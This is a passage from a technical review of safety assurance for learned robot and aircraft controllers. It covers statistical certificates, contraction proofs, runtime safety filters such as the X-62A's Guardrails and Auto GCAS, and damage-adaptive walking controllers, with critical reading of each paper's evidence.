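Statistical model checking turns the argument about clean trials into a procedure. An engineer chooses a tolerable failure rate ε and an acceptable chance δ of wrongly concluding that the controller meets it. A program then simulates the controller in randomly drawn scenarios, each consisting of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. If enough scenarios pass without a failure, the program certifies with confidence 1 − δ that the controller's failure rate is at most ε.

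*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) set both values to 1% and checked 25 publicly available policies for simulated walking and hopping robots. Only six passed, and none of the four humanoid policies did. The paper's own method runs the check during training. Whenever a policy fails, the method adds the failed scenarios to the training set and resumes training until a policy passes.

Testing one candidate after another gives bad policies several chances to pass by luck. For a single test fixed in advance, 459 consecutive scenarios without a failure would be enough, since a policy that fails 1% of the time has just under a 1% chance of passing them all (0.99⁴⁵⁹). But if ten candidates each had a 1% chance of passing wrongly, the chance that at least one did so would be almost 10%. The procedure in *SMC-ES* requires well over 1,000 consecutive scenarios without a failure. A policy that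 fails 1% of the time has only a 0.004% chance of passing 1,000 in a row, so even 100 such candidates would raise the total chance of a wrong certificate to no more than about 0.4%.

The method took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores to produce a certified policy for a simulated humanoid. The paper describes this humanoid as never falling, whatever its starting state, but this overstates the result because the certificate allows falls in up to 1% of scenarios.

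A certificate of this kind needs a set of starting states large enough that the robot won't soon leave it, but a set that is too large may include states from which no controller could recover. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) let the set grow during training. They begin with a simplified linear model of the robot and use a Lyapunov function to find an ellipsoid of states that a simple controller can manage. They then train a neural policy on starting states from this ellipsoid, using an evolution strategy that tries many small random changes to the weights and moves the weights in the direction that scored best over whole runs. Once the policy passes the statistical check, the program stretches the ellipsoid along one axis, and training and checking start again. If no policy passes, the program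 returns to the last certified policy and tries another axis. It stops when the ellipsoid can't grow further along any axis.

They applied this to a cart balancing a pole, with four state variables, and to a quadrotor, with twelve. The final regions had 6.14 and 224 times the volume of the initial ellipsoids, respectively. Because volume grows quickly with the number of dimensions, both figures correspond to a region about 57% wider per dimension on average. Policies from ordinary reinforcement learning, trained with domain randomisation, failed in about 2.5% to 48% of scenarios in the initial regions and about 7% to 54% in the enlarged ones.

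The certificate bounds the failure rate at 1%, with 99% confidence, for simulated runs of a fixed length. It assumes that starting states are spread evenly over the region and that disturbances follow the distribution used in the check. Failures could cluster in one corner of the region, so a robot that often started there could fail far more than 1% of the time.

Curcio and colleagues also tested the final policies on real hardware, with and without a powerful fan blowing at it. The version trained with noise tracked its targets most accurately on the quadrotor, while the simple controller behind the initial ellipsoid failed in the wind. These trials are encouraging but separate from the certificate. Both policies from the first stage of quadrotor training had also passed the check on their smaller region, but they failed to complete a course of waypoints in a more detailed simulator. The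 team leaves four-legged and humanoid robots to future work. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) later adopted the same protocol for very small networks. One reason it gives is that evolution strategies score whole runs, so they still work at high control rates, where successive states are almost identical and ordinary reinforcement learning struggles.

### A certificate that disturbed motions converge

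Contraction is a property of the motion itself, and a proof of it would cover every disturbance below a given size instead of a random sample. A system is contracting if any two of its motions approach each other exponentially. For example, let

x′ = −2x + w,

where w is a disturbance that varies over time. If two runs start at different values of x but experience the same disturbance, the gap e between them follows e′ = −2e and shrinks to 14% of its original size within a second. If the two disturbances differ by up to 0.1, the gap settles at 0.05 or less. A robot with this property would return to its intended motion after a shove.

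We usually have to measure the distance between a robot's motions in a way that depends on its state. A matrix M(x), called a contraction metric, defines this distance through V = eᵀM(x)e, where e is now a list of differences in position, speed and so on. The motions converge if V′ ≤ −αV for some positive rate α. Finding a suitable M by hand is very difficult for a robot with many joints.

*ContractionPPO* (Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to compute the metric M and another to control the robot. PPO is a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Training adds a penalty whenever a simulated motion violates the inequality, with a margin for error. The metric network uses information that only the simulator provides, such as the robot's exact position and velocity, so only the control network runs on the real robot.

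The intended guarantee is that motions converge exponentially and that a bounded disturbance causes only a bounded deviation. It rests on three assumptions:

- The robot's equations of motion are smooth.
- Neither network reacts too strongly to small changes in its inputs.
- The robot stays within the region of states that training covered.

The first is questionable for walking because the forces on a leg change abruptly whenever a foot lands. The third is an assumption about behaviour that a safety proof would normally have to establish.

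The proof also has a sign error. The certificate requires AᵀM + MA + M′ + αM to be zero or negative in every direction, where A describes how small differences between motions evolve. The proof bounds the first three terms by a sum of constants, S, but then subtracts α instead of adding it. The resulting condition, that the system is contracting whenever S is less than α, cannot be right, because a larger α requires faster convergence and should be harder to certify.

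The system x′ = x − x³, with x between −1 and 1 and M = 1, shows the problem. Two runs that start just above and just below zero move apart, to 1 and −1 respectively. Yet S is 4, so the paper's condition would certify the system as contracting with α = 5. With the correct sign, the bound is S + α, which is never negative, so this argument cannot certify any robot. The training penalty still pushes the policy towards contraction at the sampled states, but it does not prove contraction at the states between them.

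The case for ContractionPPO therefore rests on its experiments, which tested a handstand on a moving platform rather than ordinary walking. The robot, a small four-legged Unitree Go1, had to stay within 0.8 m of its starting point. In hardware tests it did so, even in winds of up to 9.6 m/s that it had not met in training. With three other learned controllers, including one based on RMA, it drifted beyond 0.8 m. Zinage and colleagues also used the method to stabilise a humanoid, the Booster T1, on a moving platform.

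The paper gives two different failure rates for the simulated handstands. Its table lists no failures in 2,500 episodes, which would support a 95% upper bound of 0.12% on the failure rate for platform movements of the kind tested, but its text gives an average failure rate of 10%.

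## The X-62A: a runtime safety filter on a fighter jet

The X-62A is an F-16 fighter jet that the US Air Force modified to test experimental flight controllers. In September 2024, a pilot repeatedly tried to fly it past limits on its altitude and position, and a program called Guardrails altered the pilot's commands to keep the jet within them. Guardrails doesn't require proof of how the pilot will behave, and it wouldn't require it of a neural network in the pilot's place. This approach, called runtime assurance, suits learned controllers like ANYmal's because they are too large to verify and no number of trials can prove them safe.

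### An unproven controller with a trusted backup

The classic form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches from a primary controller to a simple backup when the machine is about to leave its safe set. Engineers usually verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, but not the primary controller, which can be a person, a neural network or any software too complicated to verify.

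Hobbs and colleagues describe a switching rule in which the monitor predicts the state that the primary controller's next command would lead to. If that state is in the safe set, the monitor allows the command. Otherwise, the backup takes over. For example, the unloaded cart at 4 m/s has to start braking at least 8 m from the wall. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the primary controller commands coasting at 8.5 m, the cart would reach 8.1 m by the next check, so the monitor allows the command. At 8.1 m, coasting would bring the cart to 7.7 m, so the backup brakes instead.

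The design also needs a rule for switching back. If the primary controller regains control as soon as the state is safe again, the cart may alternate between coasting and full braking several times a second, which wears out the brakes and shakes the load. A latched design avoids this by leaving the backup in control until a separate condition holds, such as the cart having stopped.

Simplex is the basis of ASTM F3269, ASTM's first standard for runtime assurance on unmanned aircraft. A later version also allows filters that modify commands instead of switching to a backup. The standard allows several backups, such as separate ones for avoiding the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones, but they can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and cross a forbidden boundary. If separate backups take turns, the aircraft may cross the boundary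 while avoiding the ground. A combined backup could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more to develop and is harder to verify.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best-known runtime assurance system in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014. The pilot is the primary controller. The backup is an automatic recovery that rolls the wings level and then pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The system repeatedly predicts the path of this recovery and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system starts the recovery and continues it until the aircraft is clear.

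In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at almost 9 g. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 (5,200 to 2,400 m) in under ten seconds, while the instructor called over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet (900 m) above the ground.

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014 (*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*). In *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, Weber (2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground. AFRL estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these accidents. The F-35 has carried the system since 2019, and Aviation Week reported in 2026 that the Navy would add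 it to two more types of jet.

According to Air Combat Command, the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure in 103 test flights before deployment. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate is below 0.18% with 95% confidence. The rule assumes that the recoveries were independent, which is doubtful because they averaged about 16 per flight.

The developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. This order makes sense because the system can't protect pilots who switch it off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots do so. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Engineers concluded from the results that a recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than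 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 310 m in that time.

### Learned agents in the cockpit

Learned agents had flown the X-62A before the Guardrails tests. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes 21 test flights in 2022 and 2023. In some, a learned agent fought mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 m) of each other. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. At that pace, it would have been hard to verify the whole controller again after every change.

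Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the agent at any time, though they never had to during the dogfights. They were in effect both the monitor and the backup. This works when people have time to recognise a problem and are able to solve it, but the 2016 dive shows that pilots can fail too.

Ryan (2026) reports in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* that in April 2026 an AI agent flying the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another jet 27 times in eight flights. A parallel programme tested safety rules meant to keep an autonomous agent within limits set by its operators, but Ryan gives no results for those tests.

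### Simulating the way out

The cart's safe set is a short formula, but a jet's would be hard to write down or store in a table. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) models the aircraft with eight numbers: roll, pitch, heading, two horizontal coordinates, altitude, roll rate and load factor, which is the g-force on the pilot. A table with 100 values for each would have 10¹⁶ entries. Guardrails avoids the table by simulating the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state.

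The backup maneuver is a level half turn in whichever direction is shorter. At a bank angle φ and speed V, the turn has a radius of V²/(g tan φ), where g is gravitational acceleration, and a load factor of 1/cos φ. For example, at 200 m/s and 60 degrees of bank, the radius is about 2.4 km, the pilot feels 2 g, and the half turn takes 37 seconds. If a boundary is only 2 km ahead, this turn starts too late, even though the aircraft is still well inside its permitted airspace.

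The program first defines a margin h for a single state. The altitude margins are the distances to the floor and the ceiling, and the margin for the boundary is based on the time until the aircraft would reach it. The overall h is the smallest of these values, so a negative h means that the aircraft has broken at least one limit. The program then simulates the backup for T seconds and computes

m(x) = min{ b(x_T), the smallest h(x_t) for t from 0 to T },

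where x is the present state and x_t is the simulated state after t seconds. The function b is non-negative only inside a backup safe set, a set of states that lies within the limits and that the aircraft never leaves while the backup is in control. So m is non-negative if the aircraft can carry out the manoeuvre without breaking a limit and end it somewhere safe.

A simulation of T seconds guarantees safety for longer than T seconds. Suppose m is non-negative now and the aircraft follows the backup for one second. A new simulation from there repeats the old path without its first second and adds a second at the end. The repeated part was already within the limits, and the added second is too, because it begins in the backup safe set and stays there. So m is still non-negative, and the same argument applies to every later second. The backup can therefore keep the aircraft within the region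 of non-negative m forever.

The argument depends on the backup safe set. Singletary and colleagues give the example of all states in which the half turn is complete. Taken literally, this set doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because an aircraft can have turned around and still be below the altitude floor. Their intention is clear enough for a single straight boundary, where an aircraft flying level and away from the boundary can continue indefinitely. Inside a closed boundary, the aircraft would eventually reach the opposite side, so the manoeuvre would have to end in something like a permanent circle.

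### Blending instead of switching

A filter can use this region without waiting until the last moment and then taking over completely. The usual tool is a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is non-negative in the safe region and for which some available command always satisfies

h′ ≥ −αh,

where h′ is the rate of change of h and α is a positive constant. The inequality lets h fall quickly while it is large but only slowly near zero, so h never becomes negative. At every moment, the filter picks the command closest to the primary controller's that satisfies the inequality.

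For the cart, let d be the distance to the wall and h = d − v²/2. If the cart slows at a rate u, then h′ = −v + vu, and the inequality becomes u ≥ 1 − αh/v. With α = 1 per second and a speed of 4 m/s, the cart may coast when it is 12 m from the wall, but must brake at 0.5 m/s² or more at 10 m and at 1 m/s² at 8 m.

Guardrails could use m in place of h, but it would then have to calculate how m changes with the state. That means tracking how a small change in each of the eight numbers would shift every later point on the simulated path, which adds 64 quantities to the simulation. Singletary and colleagues avoid this with a blend:

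command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command,

λ = exp(−β max(0, m)),

where β is a positive constant. Far from any limit, m is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has almost full control. When m reaches zero, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. The aircraft can't leave the safe region without m passing through zero, and at that point it is following the backup, which keeps it in the region.

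On the cart, m is the distance that would remain after a full stop, d − v²/2. Suppose β is 1 per metre and the primary controller keeps commanding the cart to coast. At 10 m from the wall and 4 m/s, m is 2 and λ is 0.14, so the cart brakes at 0.14 m/s². The braking increases as the wall approaches, and the cart eventually stops less than a millimetre from it. The guarantee includes no spare distance, so engineers who want some have to move the limit.

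### Fourteen test points

Guardrails flew on the X-62A five times between 9 and 20 September 2024 and completed 14 test points. A human pilot was the primary controller throughout, so no learned agent flew under Guardrails' supervision, although the method treats human pilots and learned agents the same way.

In the altitude test, the permitted band ran from 18,700 to 22,700 feet (5,700 to 6,900 m). The pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and later to dive through the floor, but the aircraft stayed within the band. The factor λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. When the pilot turned away from the ceiling, λ quickly fell to zero.

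The position limit was a straight boundary, which the pilot approached head-on. Guardrails gradually banked the aircraft until it was flying parallel to the boundary. For about 25 seconds, the pilot then commanded hard rolls towards the forbidden side, but λ was close to 1 and the aircraft barely responded. In a later test, the pilot descended towards the floor and the boundary at the same time. Guardrails banked the aircraft by 75 degrees, and the pilot tried but failed to roll it back towards the boundary, then flew away and tried again to cross it. The last test that Singletary and colleagues describe lasted ten minutes and included several such attempts. The altitude and position limits held in all these tests.

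The load limit, from 0.2 to 4 g, did not hold exactly. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the measured load exceeded the limit by fractions of a g. Guardrails doesn't use the simulated backup for this limit. It simply cuts off the commanded load at 4 g, which would be enough if the aircraft approached the command smoothly, as the model assumes. The real actuators are more complicated and overshoot. Singletary and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a margin or modelling the actuators in more detail, but they still report a success rate of 100%. (Singletary runs a company that develops such filters.)

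Even 14 independent successes would only rule out a failure rate above 19%, so the case for Guardrails rests mainly on the argument about the safe region. The flights test whether the model behind that argument is good enough, but a human opponent may not be the hardest test. The attack policies made ANYmal fall far more often than the volunteers with joysticks did. A learned agent on the X-62A could likewise come across command sequences that exploit differences between the model and the aircraft, even if nobody trained it to.

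### When the predicted escape is wrong

The model behind Guardrails leaves out wind. In the half turn at 200 m/s and 60 degrees of bank, a steady wind of 20 m/s towards the boundary would carry the aircraft about 380 m closer to it than the simulation predicts. The model also doesn't predict changes in speed, and the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some of the tests. Losing speed in a steep turn can cause a stall. A level turn at 75 degrees of bank requires 3.9 times the lift of straight flight, which almost doubles the minimum speed needed to avoid stalling. Singletary and colleagues propose adding limits on the pitch angle and the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air.

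Singletary and colleagues defend the simple model by pointing to drones, four-legged robots and hopping robots on which filters with even simpler models have worked. They also argue that theorems extending a guarantee from a simple model to the full machine could cover the aircraft, but they do not calculate the size of the resulting error.

A change to the body is harder to handle. With the crates on, the cart can't make the safe stop its filter predicts, and a sudden switch to the backup ends in a collision at 2 m/s. Blending barely helps. If β is 1 per metre and the primary controller keeps telling the cart to coast, a cart approaching at 4 m/s still hits the wall at about 1.8 m/s. An aircraft with a damaged control surface would have the same problem if it could no longer turn as tightly as the simulation predicts.

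Hobbs and colleagues describe a way to handle bounded errors. The program computes every state the backup manoeuvre could reach under disturbances within the bounds (its reachable set), rather than a single path, and checks that the whole set stays within the limits. This would cover the wind, and also the crates if the bounds allowed for braking as weak as 0.75 m/s². With fixed bounds, the machine always has to behave as if the worst case applied, like the cart in the first section. Other filters adapt to disturbances as they run.

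Auto GCAS also depends on GPS and its terrain map, as AFRL notes, so it can't avoid an obstacle missing from the map. A navigation fault could make Auto GCAS worse than no protection, because the program might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore monitors its inputs and disables the recovery when a system it relies on fails.

It also doesn't start a recovery when the aircraft is flying too slowly or at too high an angle of attack, since the manoeuvre might not work in those conditions. Guardrails similarly assumes that the aircraft is upright. A backup is only valid in states from which the machine can carry it out, and the primary controller may take the machine into other states.

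The backup doesn't always have to be proven safe in advance. A neural network can propose escape manoeuvres while the program simulates each one and stores the latest that passes. If the next proposal fails, the machine can still follow the stored one. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the network can then be a black box, as long as the model used in the simulation is accurate.

The filter must finish all of this before the next command is due. It simulates a path as a series of points, and at 200 m/s, points half a second apart are 100 m apart. The aircraft could cross a limit between two points without the filter detecting it, unless the filter uses smaller steps or adds a margin. Longer simulations take more time to compute and accumulate more error. Engineers can shorten the simulation by finding a larger backup safe set in advance, but that becomes difficult for machines with many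 state variables.

### The price of caution

A filter can also intervene too much. Guardrails began to act relatively far above the altitude floor. A larger β would keep λ low until the aircraft was closer to the floor. This would give the pilot more control for longer, but the filter would then have to take over more abruptly.

The blend also made the aircraft bounce gently up and down as λ rose and fell when the pilot kept pushing towards the floor. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced this by giving the backup more authority near the limit, but they thought it more important for the pilot to keep some control. Auto GCAS handles the same trade-off with a second mode for low flying, which has smaller safety buffers and gives less protection.

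Unnecessary interventions annoy human pilots. They also interrupt a learned controller's task and take the robot into situations that its training may not have covered.

### Robots that cannot simply stop

The easiest backup safe set is a standstill. A car can brake, a quadrotor can hover, and online checks of a robot arm's motions can rely on the arm being able to stop. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight, but it can circle, and a spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit.

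A two-legged robot in the middle of a step has no such option. If it freezes with one foot off the ground and its weight already moving past the other, it falls. Its backup has to complete the step and perhaps take several more before the robot can stand still. Whether this is possible depends on how the robot is moving when the backup takes over.

A standard simplified model shows how narrow the safe region can be. It treats the robot as a mass that moves at a constant height above the standing foot. Let x be the horizontal distance of the mass in front of that foot and v its forward speed. With the mass at a height of 0.9 m, the robot can come to rest over its next foothold if it places its foot at a distance of

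c = x + v/ω

in front of the standing foot, where ω = √(9.81/0.9), or about 3.3 per second. While the robot waits, c grows in proportion to exp(ωt).

Suppose the swinging foot needs another 0.3 seconds to land and can reach at most 0.6 m ahead. In that time c grows by a factor of 2.7, so it has to be below about 0.22 m now. A robot with its mass directly above the standing foot and a speed of 0.6 m/s has a c of 0.18 m and can still stop with its next step. At 0.8 m/s, c is 0.24 m, and one step is no longer enough. A push can add that much speed almost instantly, so a filter for a walking robot needs a margin for pushes as well as for bad commands. Engineers have applied runtime assurance to walking robots and exoskeletons, but their backups are much harder to design than a braking manoeuvre.

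### Learned safety filters

When a safe region is too complicated to derive, engineers can train a neural network to act as the control barrier function. Training adjusts the network until it satisfies the barrier inequality at many sampled states, but the safety guarantee requires the inequality to hold at every state in the region.

For example, suppose a network learns the cart's safe distance from samples at speeds of 1 and 3 m/s, where the correct values are 0.5 and 4.5 m. If it learns the straight line 2v − 1.5, it makes no error on its training data. But at 4 m/s, the line gives 6.5 m when the cart needs 8 m. A filter that waited until the cart was 6.5 m from the wall to brake would let it hit the wall at 1.7 m/s.

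Nath and colleagues tested a learned filter of this kind in 2025 on a simulated wheeled robot that followed a path from a learned planner. The filter regularly overrode commands that it classified as unsafe, but only 46.4% of 1,000 runs stayed safe. They attribute the failures to training, which typically enforces the barrier conditions only at sampled states. They ran the filter on one simulated task, as a comparison for their own method, so the result is weak evidence of how often learned filters fail in general.

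Their own method, which verifies a small path-following network, certified every starting state in the same test. A learned barrier function would need a similar check before anyone could rely on it, and verification tools would again limit the size of the network. Guardrails avoids that check by calculating its margin from a simulated manoeuvre, but this works only if the aircraft can fly the manoeuvre as predicted.

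## LocoFormer and legged metamachines: walking after the body changes

A robot that breaks a leg can no longer move as its engineers simulated, so it has to find another way. LocoFormer, a walking controller from 2025, has kept robots walking with a locked knee, on stilts and after researchers cut off their lower legs. Engineers at Northwestern University build "legged metamachines" from modules that can keep moving after losing parts. It is much harder to predict which changes such robots will survive, or what they will do in the seconds before they recover.

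### Self-models and gait maps

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson presented a four-legged robot that could work out the shape of its body. A program kept about 15 candidate models of the body and looked for the movement on which their predictions disagreed most. The robot made that movement and measured how its body tilted, and the program adjusted the models to fit. After about 15 rounds, the program used the most accurate model as a simulator to find a gait. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot repeated the process and moved forward again with a different gait. It needed few physical movements, so its recovery time depended mainly on how long the computer took to run about 250,000 simulations.

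In *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013) point out that only half of the runs produced a correct model. Their own method keeps the model of the intact robot, without trying to diagnose the damage, and looks for gaits that work equally well in that model and in reality, such as those that never put weight on the broken leg. The search took 25 tests on a six-legged robot and about 20 minutes.

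In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues cut the time to about a minute by doing most of the search before the robot was damaged. They described each gait of a six-legged robot by the share of time each leg spends on the ground, in steps of a quarter, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 types of gait. A program repeatedly altered a stored gait at random, simulated the new version, and kept it if it was the fastest of its type so far. After 40 million attempts, which took about two weeks, the resulting map contained about 13,000 gaits with their predicted speeds.

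A damaged robot tries a promising gait from the map, measures its speed and corrects the predictions for similar gaits. After one test of a gait y, and ignoring measurement noise, the new prediction for a gait x is

P(x) + k(x, y)(measured speed of y − P(y)),

where P is the speed in the map and k measures similarity, from 0 to 1. Suppose the map predicts 0.30 m/s for y but the robot manages only 0.10. A gait with a similarity of 0.5 and a prediction of 0.28 m/s then drops to 0.18, while a very different gait keeps its prediction. A few tests can therefore rule out most gaits that rely on the broken leg. The search stops when a measured speed exceeds 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait.

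| Condition | Standard gait | Median speed after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| One leg without power | 0.03 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| One leg missing | 0.04 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 m/s | 0.17 m/s |

Cully and colleagues ran 40 experiments for each condition. The damaged robots took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials to recover, and 90% of the recoveries took between 24 and 134 seconds.

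### LocoFormer's long memory

Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) replaced the explicit search with LocoFormer, a neural network that adapts while the robot walks. They trained it in simulation on about 100,000 computer-generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. The robots differed in their joints, masses, motor settings and many other properties. The network never receives a description of the body, so it has to infer the body's properties from how it responds to commands.

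RMA, the earlier walking controller that estimates payload and friction, uses half a second of history. That is too short to tell so many different bodies apart, so LocoFormer can use up to 18 seconds. It is a transformer, a network that stores internal values from earlier steps and gives more weight to those most relevant to the present one. To limit computation, it divides the past into segments of 128 steps and stores the values of only the previous segment. Those values already contain information from the segment before that, so each layer extends the memory by one segment. Six layers reach back six segments, which with the current one makes 7 × 128 = 896 steps, or about 18 seconds at 50 steps per second.

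After training, the weights stay fixed and only the stored values change. These values persist when the robot falls and starts again. During training, each simulated robot could fall and retry for a random amount of time before a final attempt, so the network could learn to use its early failures. Training took about 500 times as much computation as training a policy for one robot.

Liu and colleagues first tested the network in simulation on ten existing robots that were not in the training set. It averaged 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1 for progress towards a goal, compared with 0.99 for policies trained specifically for each robot. After five seconds of practice, its average rose to 0.98.

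They then changed the bodies of real robots:

| Change | Behaviour | Time to adapt |
|---|---|---|
| One knee locked | Tipped forwards, then shifted its weight back and walked on three legs | 2 to 3 s |
| Wheels locked | Switched from rolling to walking, and back after release | "Quickly" |
| Extra mass | Adjusted its gait and kept its balance | Not stated |
| Stilts on the legs | Took a few unsteady steps, then walked steadily | "Quickly" |
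| Lower legs cut off | Stepped in place, then walked on its knees with large thigh swings | 7 to 8 s |
| Walking on two legs without ankle motors | Failed at first, then walked steadily | Third attempt |

For the severed legs, a caption in the paper gives "tens of seconds" instead of 7 to 8. Liu and colleagues do not state how many times they ran each hardware test or how often the robot fell, so the tests show that these recoveries are possible but not how often they succeed.

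### Policies that use a description of the body

Other controllers receive a description of the body as an input. Bohlinger and Peters (2025), in *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization*, trained a policy called URMAv2 on 50 robot designs and up to 10 million variations of them. The policy receives facts about each joint, such as its axis and torque limit, along with its current position and speed.

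Bohlinger and Peters tested the policy on unfamiliar bodies by leaving one robot out of training and then running the policy on it. The policy controlled two real four-legged robots very well, even though one had a spine joint that no other robot in the set had. A humanoid, the Booster T1, walked forwards and sideways but fell regularly when turning or walking backwards. On another humanoid, the Unitree H1, the policy was too unstable to transfer. When they included the H1 in training, it walked well in every direction.

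In *PolyMorph*, Jeon and colleagues (2026) report success rates for a policy that reads a standard file listing a robot's parts, joints and masses. They ran it on two four-legged robots over a 50 m outdoor route with slopes and steps. For the three-legged trials, they locked the joints of one leg, and for the two-legged trials, the robot stood on two legs.

| Configuration | Completed runs |
|---|---|
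| Four legs | 20 of 20 |
| Three legs | 20 of 20 |
| Two legs | 9 of 10 |
| Three legs, in an arrangement not used in training | 7 of 10 |

In the three failures in the last row, the robot didn't lift its foot high enough and caught it on a branch or a raised edge. With only ten runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 61% at 95% confidence. Oh and colleagues consider the policy reliable only within the range of bodies covered by training.

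A description of a robot becomes inaccurate when the robot breaks or picks up a load. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a network that estimates part of the description while the robot operates. From the last 0.4 seconds of movement, the network estimates the range and torque limit of each joint and the mass of the trunk. The walking policy uses these estimates in place of the original values.

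They tested it on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot weighing 15.7 kg, with ten trials per condition. In the comparison trials, the same policy still used the description of an unmodified robot.

| Change | Original description | Estimated description |
|---|---|---|
| Front right leg limited to 30% of its range | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Front right leg limited to 10% of its range | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
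| 2.5 kg load | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 5 kg load | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The estimates clearly helped, but the robot failed half of its trials with a 5 kg load and seven of ten with the most restricted leg. Li and colleagues are therefore too generous when they write that it walks stably with that load and with a fully locked leg.

### Legged metamachines

In *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs*, Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025) built robots from modular legs so that the body is easy to change. Each module consists of two rigid links joined by a sphere that contains a motor, a battery, sensors and a small computer. It has only one joint, weighs about 1.4 kg and is 62 cm long when straight. A single module can roll at 0.46 m/s, turn on the spot and jump 37 cm off the ground.

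People bolt the modules together. Each module has 18 docking points and each connection allows three orientations, so two modules can join in 18 × 18 × 3 = 972 ways. Removing duplicates and arrangements in which the parts collide leaves 435. With five modules, there are about 100 billion possible bodies.

To search so many designs, Yu and colleagues generated 500,000 random ones and trained a network to compress each into eight numbers. An optimisation program picked points in this eight-dimensional space, and the network turned them back into designs. For each design, the program simulated 4,096 random poses to find a good starting posture, then trained a walking policy from scratch. It used the reward the policy earned late in training to choose where to search next.

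The researchers built three of the resulting designs, with three, four and five modules, and a five-module quadruped they had designed by hand. They trained the policies in simulation on flat ground, randomly varying mass, friction and link length. Without further tuning, all four robots walked outdoors on surfaces including sand, mud, grass and gravel. Single modules rolled on concrete and brick but not on grass.

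To handle damage, the team trained separate policies for the intact quadruped and for versions that had lost one leg, both hind legs or all but one module. They then trained a single transformer to imitate all of these policies from the last three seconds of sensor readings and commands, without a list of the remaining modules. The intact robot moved about as fast with the transformer as with the original policy, and the damaged robots usually travelled further with the transformer.

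The tests on the real robot used the same combinations of missing legs as the training, but with the legs cut in different places. Yu and colleagues tested new combinations, such as the loss of two diagonally opposite legs, only in simulation. In those simulations, the transformer almost always did better than the original policy, but the comparison is weak because the original policy had trained only on an intact body. The transformer also performed reasonably well in another simulated test, in which one or two motors went limp but stayed attached.

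The work appeared in the journal PNAS in March 2026, according to Live Science. The experiments support a narrower claim than the one in Northwestern University's *These robots are born to run — and never die* (2026), that the robots "keep moving no matter what's thrown at them". A remote computer ran the policies over Wi-Fi, so losing the connection would have stopped every module at once, although the basic walking policy is small enough to run on a module. The transformer also kept receiving sensor readings from the severed modules, but a module with a crushed battery could not send them.

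### What engineers could have predicted

Engineers can simulate any particular kind of damage before it happens. The simulator correctly ranked the three automatically designed metamachines by speed on flat ground, although a random ranking would be right one time in six. Engineers could also draw thousands of bodies from LocoFormer's generator, simulate each one and bound the failure rate. That bound would not cover a robot with its lower legs cut off, because the generator never produces such a body.

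In these results, the range of bodies a policy trained on is only a loose guide to which bodies it can handle. Li and colleagues trained their policy with up to 7 kg of extra mass, yet the real robot failed half of its trials with a 5 kg load. The policy has to handle the load together with every other difference between the simulator and the real robot.

Policies can also work outside the range. LocoFormer walked on severed legs, and URMAv2 handled an unfamiliar spine joint but not an unfamiliar humanoid. An engineer could not have predicted from these works which of the two URMAv2 would handle. Successes outside the range are particularly weak evidence when nobody reports the failures, because they don't show where a policy stops working.

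Even deciding whether a body lies within the trained range is difficult. Suppose 30 independent properties describe a robot, and each has a 90% chance of lying within its trained range. The chance that all 30 do is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so almost every new robot would fall outside the range in some respect. The Berkeley Humanoid, for example, has two angled hip joints, while LocoFormer's generator allows only one. LocoFormer still scored 0.98 on it in simulation.

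A search for failures, like the search that made ANYmal fall, would have to cover possible bodies as well as disturbances. None of these controllers comes with a certified prediction for a new body.

### Before the robot recovers

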